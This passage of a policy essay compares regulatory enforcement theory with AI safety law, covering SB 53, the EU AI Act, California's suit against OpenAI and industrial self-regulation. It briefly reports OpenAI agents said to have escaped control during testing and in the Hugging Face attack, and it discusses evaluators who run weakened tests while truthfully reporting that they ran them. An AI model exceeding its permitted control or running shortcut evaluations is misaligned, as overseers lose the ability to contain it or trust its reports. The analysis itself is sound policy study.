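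They wanted to keep the threat of penalties. They cite Chester Bowles, who helped run American price controls during the Second World War. He reckoned that 20 per cent of people will obey any regulation, 5 per cent will try to evade it, and the other 75 per cent will obey as long as they think the 5 per cent will be caught. These percentages were an administrator's impression, with no data behind them. But if he was roughly right, leniency towards the few evaders would eventually lead the 75 per cent to stop obeying too.

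An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives some support to inspectors' judgement. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator, which visited a randomly chosen half of 960 industrial plants much more often than usual. Pollution hardly fell. Inspectors had already chosen to visit many of the worst plants, and the regulator reserved its costly penalties for extreme cases, so the extra visits mostly found breaches it would not punish.

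### What happened in nursing homes

Braithwaite and another criminologist, Toni Makkai, tested his ideas in Australian nursing homes. Around 1990 their team interviewed the managers of 410 homes and compared the answers with government inspectors' ratings of each home on 31 standards of care. Managers who expected heavier penalties did not comply noticeably better, and the likelihood of getting caught mattered little, if at all. These results fit poorly with the enforcement view, and also with the idea that a severe sanction at the top makes the lower levels of the pyramid work.

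They then looked at how the inspectors behaved. Some teams made clear that they disapproved of a breach but treated the manager as a decent person who could put it right. In the homes these teams visited, compliance had improved by 39 per cent at the next inspection, about two years later. It fell by about as much in homes whose inspectors treated managers as wrongdoers. Compliance did not show the same improvement where teams were understanding but expressed no disapproval, so the study does not support friendliness alone.

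The government did not assign inspectors to homes at random, and the inspectors also supplied the ratings, so a team that gets on well with a manager may rate the home more generously the second time. Christine Parker, an Australian regulation scholar, and Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen later surveyed 999 large Australian businesses about their dealings with the competition regulator. They reported in 2009 that few had experienced enforcement that fully followed the pyramid, and found only partial support for its predicted effects.

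### Objections to climbing one step at a time

Robert Baldwin and Julia Black describe several problems with responsive regulation in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008). A regulator may deal with a company too seldom for a pattern of reward and punishment to form. A company may respond mainly to its competitors or its own culture and pay little attention to the regulator. Where one breach could be catastrophic, starting with persuasion and escalating to penalties may take too long.

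Parker's objection is political. In *The "Compliance" Trap* (2006) she argues that a regulator can punish severely only if the public and politicians agree that the conduct is wrong. Without that support, businesses will call tough enforcement unfair and lobby against the agency. If the agency avoids this conflict, companies learn that the law does not matter much.

### The FAA and the 737 MAX

In 2015 the FAA moved towards the base of the pyramid. If a pilot or an airline broke a rule because of a flawed procedure, a simple mistake or a lack of skill, inspectors would normally agree on a correction rather than open a penalty case. The FAA kept penalties for reckless or deliberate breaches and for anyone who would not fix the problem. It hoped people would report more if they were less afraid of punishment. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress,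 reported that the FAA had not evaluated whether the policy was achieving its goals.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, a single faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had told the FAA staff who decided on pilot training that MCAS operated only in rare high-speed conditions, although the company had extended it to low speeds. The FAA had then agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

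The MAX is an imperfect test of the 2015 policy, because Boeing applied for certification in 2012 and the FAA had delegated such work to manufacturers for much longer. But it is a fair test of cooperation in general, which assumes that the regulator can see evasion. The FAA depended on Boeing for the facts that would have given it reason to stop trusting the company.

The penalties were also too small to matter. In December 2015 Boeing settled several earlier cases by paying $12 million and promising to improve its compliance, and it agreed to pay up to $24 million more if it failed. In 2021 the FAA collected $5.4 million of that, which was less than an hour of Boeing's revenue.

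The FAA could have grounded the MAX after the first crash, when its own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. Instead, it issued new instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when China, the European Union and others had already done so. The grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing over $20 billion. Baldwin and Black's warning about catastrophic risks fits this case closely.

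The FAA responded faster after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. It barred Boeing from building more than 38 of the aircraft a month until quality improved, and raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. A production cap is a more credible threat than a grounding because it hurts the company immediately and the regulator can relax it when the company fixes the problems.

### Where SB 53 sits on the pyramid

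California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), such a company must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. It must review the framework at least once a year. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days (Public.law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). Another law firm, ZwillGen, notes that the company may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance.

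Only California's Attorney General can sue for breaches of SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that penalties scale with severity, up to $1 million per violation. The smallest company covered by the law's main duties takes in that much revenue in about 17 hours.

Ayres and Braithwaite had proposed something similar, which they called enforced self-regulation. Each company would write its own rules, a regulator would approve them or send them back as too weak, and breaking the approved rules would break the law. SB 53 leaves out the approval step. According to a California Legislature analysis, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain how they handle catastrophic risk.

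This suggests that the law penalizes a company for breaking its published framework but lets it weaken the framework if it discloses the change and its reasons. If the law had applied to Anthropic in 2024, the company could have been fined for finishing its tests three days late, but not for then doubling the testing interval to six months and publishing its reasons.

The text mostly supports this reading of open loosening. The company has to give a reason, but nobody has to find it adequate. The 30-day publication period also starts with the change, so the company could release a model under the looser rule before the public reads about it. The ban on false statements sets one limit, because a company could be liable if it claimed technical necessity when its real reason was cost. DLA Piper (2025), a third law firm, notes that the act does not define "material modification". A company could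 try to call a change minor under SB 53, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it narrowed its security standard.

The law is weaker against silent breaches than the reading implies, because the state has to find them. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the act provides no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The act also does not clearly cover a company that keeps the wording of a threshold but gradually changes how it measures models against it.

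A company can also keep its voluntary policy separate from the document that the state can enforce. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy, so it can loosen the voluntary policy without changing the enforceable framework.

The best defence of SB 53 is that it is meant as a beginning. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents the law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks before lawmakers commit to detailed rules that may soon be out of date. This is reasonable, and published justifications are useful evidence, but it leaves California with the base of an enforcement pyramid and very little above it.

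### The European Union, New York and Illinois

The EU's AI Act has more of the upper levels of the enforcement pyramid. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Makers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and they cannot escape that duty by loosening their own frameworks. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to give the Commission's AI Office their frameworks and any updates.

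| Level | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Companies publish frameworks and report incidents, but no regulator approves the frameworks | The AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with a company |
| Order to repair | None in the act | The Commission can make a company's offers binding or request specific safeguards |
| Fine | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
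| Stop | None in the act | The Commission can request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing |

For a company with $20 billion in worldwide turnover, a 3 per cent fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission has held these powers for only a few months, so it is too early to tell whether the threat of using them is credible. Parker's objection has some force here, since most of the companies are American and their government may treat a large fine as a trade dispute.

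New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and largely follows California's approach, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to have an independent compliance audit every year from 2028, according to *United States*, Tam's summary of the state laws. An audit directly addresses the weakness that critics see in SB 53, but an auditor who only compares a company's conduct with its own framework will pass a company whose framework is undemanding.

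### The Midas Project's allegation

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework, the document that the law requires. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI committed in the framework to assess each new model in four areas (cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control) and give it a risk tier from one to three in each. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them.

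OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied. It said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the new document explained how its practices fit particular regulations. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the older framework. But the Midas Project points out that this framework has no assessment for loss of control, the risk that the Hugging Face attack had just illustrated.

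Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI assigned the tiers internally without publishing them or never assigned them. If it did assign them, it followed its framework, and the dispute is about how much SB 53 requires it to disclose, since the law also makes large developers summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. If it never assigned them, it broke its own rule. Either way, OpenAI could avoid future complaints by deleting the tiers from the framework and publishing a justification, which would probably take less work than assessing every model.

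The rule looks workable because OpenAI wrote it four months earlier and already assesses models for other dangers. The usual excuses for frontline workers who break rules don't apply, since the company had time, staff and control of the text.

Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public-interest groups to have the same information as the regulator, and the right to sue if the regulator would not act, to keep regulators and companies from becoming too close. The Midas Project used published documents to allege a violation, but it cannot sue under SB 53. The Attorney General does not appear to have brought a case on the allegation.

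### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta did sue OpenAI over something else. He announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September, served a subpoena around the end of that month and filed the suit in San Francisco on 16 November. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to comply with its own internal policies and refused to give investigators detailed information. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

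OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said OpenAI had published technical reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the claims.

The state followed the pyramid's order. It asked questions, then made a legal demand for answers, then sued after what it describes as a refusal. But Bonta sued under California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and did not seek penalties under SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53 offers only fines, whereas under the older laws a judge can order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up profits.

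Fines under the older law can be trivial or very large, depending on how a court counts violations. Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000. If each misleading statement counts separately, the total could be far higher. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson by counting misleading statements this way, under the same law and a related one.

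If the court accepts that misleading the public about safety practices is unfair competition, a company could also be liable for quietly breaking a voluntary promise that SB 53 does not cover.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend further safety measures by mid-November. iXBT's Russian news report *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* compares the proposals that Anthropic and OpenAI sent him. The companies agree on independent assessment and on reporting more incidents, but they differ over who should be able to stop a dangerous model.

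Anthropic proposed on 15 October that the Attorney General should be able to ask a court to temporarily suspend a model's release, internal use or further development if independent assessors confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm. Developers would publish risk reports at least every six months, as Anthropic already promises to do. A common fund run by the state would pay the assessors, so that they did not depend on the companies they were checking.

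OpenAI proposed on 20 October that the law should require developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arises. It argued that no single shutdown method works in every case, so a developer might need to stop training, isolate an agent, cut its access to tools or the network, or suspend a service. It also pointed out that a developer cannot always shut down copies of a model whose weights it has published. OpenAI wanted a yearly audit of whether companies follow their published rules, separate from technical tests of the models.

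Anthropic's plan gives the state a severe sanction, but a court would need time to hear the evidence. Under OpenAI's plan, the developer would still have to stop the model itself, and the law would penalise it if it didn't. That is faster when the developer notices the danger and wants to act. In the Hugging Face attack, however, OpenAI by its own account learned what its agents had done only after Hugging Face told it.

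Anthropic's idea for paying assessors has experimental support. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo and colleagues studied 473 plants in Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Auditors whom the plants chose and paid tended to report readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of the readings. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution. But the researchers could recheck a chimney with an instrument, and there is no equally simple way to recheck a judgement that a model is safe.

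### What the state recommended

The state's report came out on 16 November and went further than either company. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists its main recommendations. The state would set safety standards, and licensed auditors would test models against them. Officials might assign the auditors and could revoke the licence of any auditor that was not independent enough. Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical incident instead of 15 days. The state's standards would close the gap in SB 53, because a company could still rewrite its framework but could not go below the state's minimum.

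Officials could also order a shutdown when a company refused to contain a dangerous system. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would take effect at once, and the company could challenge it in court afterwards. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to use the mildest measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. The proposal answers Baldwin and Black's objection by letting the state skip the lower levels, and it keeps the return to persuasion that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted.

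Companies may still doubt that the state would use the power. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. A governor who shut down either company's main model would risk a good part of that money. Smaller sanctions, such as a limit on computing power or a ban on one internal use, would be easier to impose and therefore more credible, much like the FAA's cap on Boeing's production.

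None of this is law yet. KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026) reported on 2 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations. Newsom planned to order agencies the following week to start preparing for them. Newsom leaves office in January, so the decision to use any new shutdown power would fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra.

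## Where the comparison between frontline workers and AI companies breaks down

The lawmakers drafting California's bills will have to decide how freely AI companies may change their own safety frameworks. Research on road gangs and pilots is an imperfect guide because nearly all of it is about individuals. Gill limited a review of rule breaking to individuals because most of the research on organisations does the same. A company that loosens its own promise differs in several ways from a worker who takes a shortcut, and the differences do not all support the same conclusion.

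### Who wrote the rule and who gets hurt

The road gangs did not write the vibration limit, and workers who break a rule like that may know something about the job that its author does not. That is the main reason to listen to them. An AI company that calls its own rule impractical wrote that rule itself, and could have written one it was able to keep. This favours holding companies to what they wrote.

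But the first frameworks set rules for models that nobody had built. Karnofsky says he helped derive the goals from abstract ideas about what would keep risk low, and assumed that companies would object to anything they could not achieve. People writing rules for future work can be as removed from it as Hollnagel's procedure writers, who are physically distant from the work. That makes honest mistakes likely, though it does not explain why a company would present its guesses as commitments.

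Pilots who take shortcuts endanger themselves too, whereas the public would bear much of the harm from an AI company's shortcuts. In a made-up example, a company gains $2 billion by releasing a model now instead of waiting for better safeguards, but releasing now carries a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, five times the gain. But if the company is worth $1 trillion, it cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion and it would still expect to profit from the early release.

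This favours enforcing the rules and requiring outside approval to loosen them. But the contrast with industry is less sharp than it seems, because sharing a danger restrains people only if they see it. British Rail's shunters put themselves in danger by standing between the buffers. Some frontline workers also put others at risk, like the nurses who carried ampoules in their pockets. And staff at an AI company may fear a disaster that would kill them along with everyone else, although they are also under pressure to meet a release date.

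### Thresholds, publication and motive

Crews repeat a task thousands of times, whereas an AI company may cross a particular threshold only once. An airline can count how often its pilots skip a callout, rewrite the callout and count again. Nobody can test a promise to pause this way, so a claim that the promise is unworkable has to rest on argument, as Karnofsky's does. That is a reason to ask for strong arguments before loosening the promise. But a rule that nobody has ever had to apply probably contains mistakes, which is a reason to revise it.

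Pooling the experience of several companies would not help much. If a dozen companies each crossed the same threshold once, with safeguards so weak that each ran a 5 per cent risk of disaster, there would still be a 54 per cent chance that all twelve avoided disaster. But much of the work under a framework recurs, since companies test one model after another, and outsiders could audit that work much as observers audit flights.

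Workers usually don't announce their routine violations, whereas AI companies publish their revised frameworks. This is a reason to prefer revision to quiet violation, because outsiders can object to a change they can read, and having to explain a change can discourage it. Karnofsky saw this happen after Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards. When staff discussed exempting a customer from the classifiers, or changing how the classifiers worked, people often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. This is an insider's recollection, and the pressure works only on changes that the report would reveal. A company can also publish a revised framework that its staff then gradually stop following without saying so.

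Crews usually deviate from procedures to get the job done, and they gain a little time. A company that loosens a safeguard may gain customers and investment at its rivals' expense. Anthropic would reply that staying competitive lets it do safety research that benefits everyone. Gill counts rule breaking as pro-social when the main goal is to help others, even if the rule breaker also gains, and notes that observers may classify the same act differently. Outsiders cannot easily apply that test to Anthropic, because commercial motives and a desire to help others would both lead it to loosen the safeguard. They would learn more from a case in which the motives conflict, such as a safeguard that would cost the company sales without letting any rival catch up.

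The prospect of gain from breaking a rule strengthens the case for enforcement, because a penalty can cancel the gain. But penalising one company does not remove the pressure from its rivals. A rule that applies to all of them addresses both the gain and the pressure. Airlines cannot undercut one another by flying with essential equipment broken, because the FAA's master lists set the same minimum for every airline.

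### Rules that guide and promises that bind

The most basic difference is what the rules are for. A procedure tells workers how to do a task. If it makes the task harder without making it safer, it has failed, so complaints from the people who use it are evidence against it. An AI company promises to pause because it expects to be tempted to carry on, and wants to stop itself or convince others that it will stop. The promise is meant for situations where pausing is expensive, so the expense does not show that the promise is unworkable.

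Karnofsky calls this idea "binding ourselves to the mast" and rejects it as a description of Anthropic's policy. Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely, and told them to ignore him if he begged to be released. His begging did not show that the rope was too tight, and a company's wish to abandon a commitment likewise does not show that the commitment was unworkable. Outside enforcement matters as much as the commitment itself, because a company can usually release itself from a rule it has set for itself.

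In the earlier example, waiting for better safeguards would cost the company $2 billion, and its own expected loss from going ahead is $1 billion, so without a promise it goes ahead. A promise to wait would change that decision if breaking it cost the company $3 billion in lost trust.

- If waiting costs less than $1 billion, it waits anyway, and the promise changes nothing.
- If waiting costs between $1 billion and $4 billion, it waits only because of the promise.
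- If waiting costs more than $4 billion, it breaks the promise.

The promise therefore matters only when the company would rather not keep it. If openly revising the promise cost the company only $500 million in lost trust, the middle range would shrink to between $1 billion and $1.5 billion, and the company would go ahead.

This does not show that the company ought to wait. If a rival releases a similar model a week later, waiting costs $2 billion and may prevent almost none of the harm. Anyone who makes a binding promise would want to be released from it if keeping it turned out to be pointless. But it is hard to tell whether keeping a promise is pointless or merely expensive, and the company is badly placed to judge because it saves money by concluding that it is pointless.

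Karnofsky denies that the policies were ever meant to bind a company in this way. He lists three aims from 2023: to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. A substantial voluntary pause was not a core aim. He thinks none of the three aims needed ironclad commitments. He also argues that a rigid promise helps only if the people who write it foresee the future well, and otherwise makes it harder to do the right thing. He has very little confidence that he could specify in advance when a pause by one company would be wise.

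Karnofsky's critics answer that people reasonably took the policy to mean something stronger. Mowshowitz says that many people who feared the technology saw the policy as a compromise under which they could accept continued development, because Anthropic would have to stop if it could not meet its own conditions. He adds that some of Anthropic's senior staff had described the commitments in strong terms, and that the company benefited from this. If so, Karnofsky's intentions in 2023 do not settle what Anthropic owes to people who relied on the policy's text.

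Karnofsky's position also contains a tension. He relies on embarrassment to make companies pursue their goals, but he also wants people to stop presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. If people mind this less, missing a goal becomes less embarrassing. He would answer that he still wants revisions to meet some resistance, and that people should judge each change on its merits. But most outsiders don't know enough to judge the merits, though anyone can see that a company has dropped a promise.

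Mowshowitz, one of the critics, concedes that almost nobody thinks Anthropic should pause purely because it once said it would, if pausing made no sense. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about who decides whether a pause makes sense, and what consequences a company should face for changing its mind.

METR's original description of these policies, which Karnofsky helped to develop, allowed for the possibility that careless rivals might press ahead. A company could continue in that case if it had exhausted other ways of preventing the risk, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the exception and that its work was no longer safe. Competition is therefore a weak reason for releasing a company from its promise, unless the company also makes that announcement and accepts the consequences. Karnofsky now expects that such an announcement would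 alarm nobody and would teach other companies that they can scrap commitments that become inconvenient. A better excuse is the long period of ambiguous evidence about how dangerous the models are, which he says he underestimated.

Some frontline rules are also meant to stop people from doing what they will want to do. The go-around rule exists because a crew close to the runway will want to land, and a NASA launch constraint on the booster existed because managers would want to launch. How well people have followed these rules is more relevant to an AI company's promise to pause than how well they have followed checklists. The record is not encouraging, since crews rarely go around when the rule requires it and one manager kept waiving the booster constraint.

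### Evaluation staff as frontline workers

The comparison holds much better for the employees who carry out a framework. An employee who tests models for dangerous capabilities may not have written the list of tests, and may have to finish before a release date that someone else set. She repeats the task with each new model. If she has five days for tests that need eight, she is in the same position as the road gang with one saw operator.

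A tester at an AI company can also take shortcuts that are as hard to notice as a frontline worker's. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task on one attempt in ten. A tester who allows ten attempts has a 65 per cent chance of seeing it succeed at least once, but one who saves time by allowing a single attempt has only a 10 per cent chance. Both can truthfully report that they ran the test. Anthropic's lapses in the first year of its safety framework included a similar omission, which a manager reading only the results would be unlikely to find.

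Karnofsky, who has seen the risk of compliance on paper from inside the company, warns that when a safeguard seems unreasonable to the people who must put it in place, they may work hard to satisfy its letter instead of its purpose. The road company's drivers did much the same when they mimed fastening their seat belts. The industrial lessons therefore apply to these employees almost unchanged. Managers should ask them what makes the tests hard to do, correct bad instructions quickly and watch how they work. These lessons don't address whether the company's leaders may drop a promise to pause.

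### Responsible Care

The chemical industry is a closer comparison for the leading AI companies, because its companies wrote their own safety rules. After the 1984 Bhopal disaster and other accidents, the share of Americans who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

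The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. Like many AI frameworks, it left companies to set their own targets. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount. Each year a company assessed its own progress and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently fell short but had never done so, partly because competition law limits how far an industry can punish its own members.

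In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme had made its members cleaner. They followed 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the federal Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions. They weighted each chemical by how little of it a company could spill before having to report the accident, so a pound of the most toxic substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

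Companies with high emissions for their size and type were more likely to be members, as were large and well-known companies. Members improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by almost half over the period and improved faster after 1990, but members improved no faster than they had before the programme began.

Members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not show, so King and Lenox also compared each company with itself over time. The gap between members and non-members was then no longer statistically significant, but this test was weak because few companies joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore found no sign that the programme helped, but do not claim that it slowed improvement.

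In a working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also criticised the data. King and Lenox had relied partly on a reported ratio of one year's output to the previous year's, and a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might report it as 0.8, 8 or 80. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger assembled their own data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to account for differences between companies that choose to join and those that don't. Their published study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), found that membership raised a plant's weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants. Since the average plant was cutting pollution by about 4 per cent a year, this is equivalent to losing more than three years of progress.

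Membership does, however, seem to have reduced accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that it prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3 per cent. A second method gave a fall of only 0.66. The first method also gave a larger fall, 5.75 per 100 plants, for process-safety accidents and accidents that involved breaches of the codes, which is odd for a subset of all accidents. This suggests that the size of the effect is very uncertain, though both methods found fewer accidents. One possible reason for the difference from emissions is that an explosion damages a company's own plant and makes the news, while slightly higher emissions do neither. If so, companies kept their promises better where breaking them would hurt the company.

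The industry replied to King and Lenox that it had changed the programme. It said it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005, members had to have a third party certify their compliance with Responsible Care. Many critics had wanted this, but it appears to have made little difference. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) found no discernible effect on emissions. These studies may have missed a small benefit, but the results are unsurprising if the certifiers checked whether a company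 had a management system and not what it emitted.

The programme may still have helped the companies. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one chemical firm's accidents did less harm to other firms after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. King and Lenox had suggested that companies created Responsible Care to protect a shared reputation. A trade association can do that by influencing public opinion instead of reducing pollution. AI companies also share a reputation, and a framework that reassures lawmakers could be useful to them even if it changed nothing inside the company.

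Outsiders could discover all this because American factories have to report their emissions. King and Lenox thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. There is no comparable inventory of what AI models can do or how well their safeguards hold, so outsiders depend on what the companies choose to publish and what a few outside testers find.

### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

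After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police themselves. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which draws on well over 100 interviews, Joseph Rees credits INPO with much of the industry's improvement. The title refers to the fact that another bad accident at one plant would threaten all the companies.

INPO inspects every plant with teams that include employees of other plants, who know where to look for problems and take good ideas home, according to Scientific American's *Safety First*. It has more power over its members than the chemical association had. It can report a bad plant to the NRC, and had done so twice by the time of King and Lenox's study. The NRC then inspected those plants itself and ordered one to shut down. Plants also have a financial interest in each other's safety, because American law makes them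 share the cost of a major accident at any of them. Devanney, a blogger who is scornful of the NRC, says a plant would find it nearly impossible to get insurance without belonging to INPO.

INPO's own contribution is hard to measure because all the plants joined, leaving no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC changed its own rules in the same years. Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011) reports that the average radiation dose among workers who received any fell by more than 90 per cent after the accident, and that workers at nuclear plants are injured at a quarter to a fifth of the rate at fossil-fuel plants. But Texas City had good injury rates too, and in 2002 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio came close to a serious accident even though both INPO and the NRC inspected it. The consultants could not get an interview with anyone at INPO in the eight weeks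 they had. INPO's confidentiality may make plants more candid with its inspectors, but it means outsiders have to rely on INPO's own account.

King and Lenox attribute the contrast between the nuclear industry and Responsible Care partly to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They add that the nuclear industry had fewer companies and that government regulation reduced competition between them. The leading AI developers are also few, but they compete fiercely, and regulators with the power to stop them are only beginning to appear.

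After the Deepwater Horizon spill, the presidential commission told the House Natural Resources Committee that it wanted oil companies to police themselves as a supplement to government enforcement. According to Oil Change International's *API is compromised says Deepwater report*, the commission considered the American Petroleum Institute unsuitable for this role because it also lobbied for the industry and had opposed stronger safety rules. Self-policing might also have required an exemption from competition law. AI companies that agreed among themselves to delay their models could face the same legal problem, and a body that lobbied for them would be a poor choice to inspect them.

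### Questions to ask about a revision

Five questions help to separate a company that is correcting a bad rule from one that is escaping a good one.

1. Who asked for the change? A request from the staff who run the tests is better evidence that a rule does not work than a request from executives who want to release a model. But staff may ask for relief from a deadline that the executives could simply move.
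2. Who gains? If a change saves the company money and leaves the public with more risk, it needs a stronger justification. A change that benefits the company can still be right, since bad rules waste money too.
3. Did the company make the change before or after the commitment came due? Afterwards, there is already a breach to explain. A change made just beforehand avoids the breach but deserves the most suspicion, because the company already knows what keeping its word would cost. One made years ahead is easier to trust.
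4. What replaced the old rule? A replacement should deal with the same danger, and an outsider should be able to tell whether the company has met it. More reporting is useful, but it does not replace a safeguard.
5. Who outside the company checked the reasons? The checker needs access to the evidence, should not depend on the company for its income and should be able to say no.

Anthropic's 2024 decision to drop the requirement for a warning a sixfold scale-up in advance does fairly well on these questions. The requirement was unworkable, although the company changed it only after breaching it and no outsider had to agree. Dropping the pause commitment does worse. A senior adviser led the change, the company stood to gain from it, and the new reports and goals do not stop a dangerous release. Anthropic did make this change before any breach, and its trust gained a say in some later decisions,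 but nobody outside the company could veto it.
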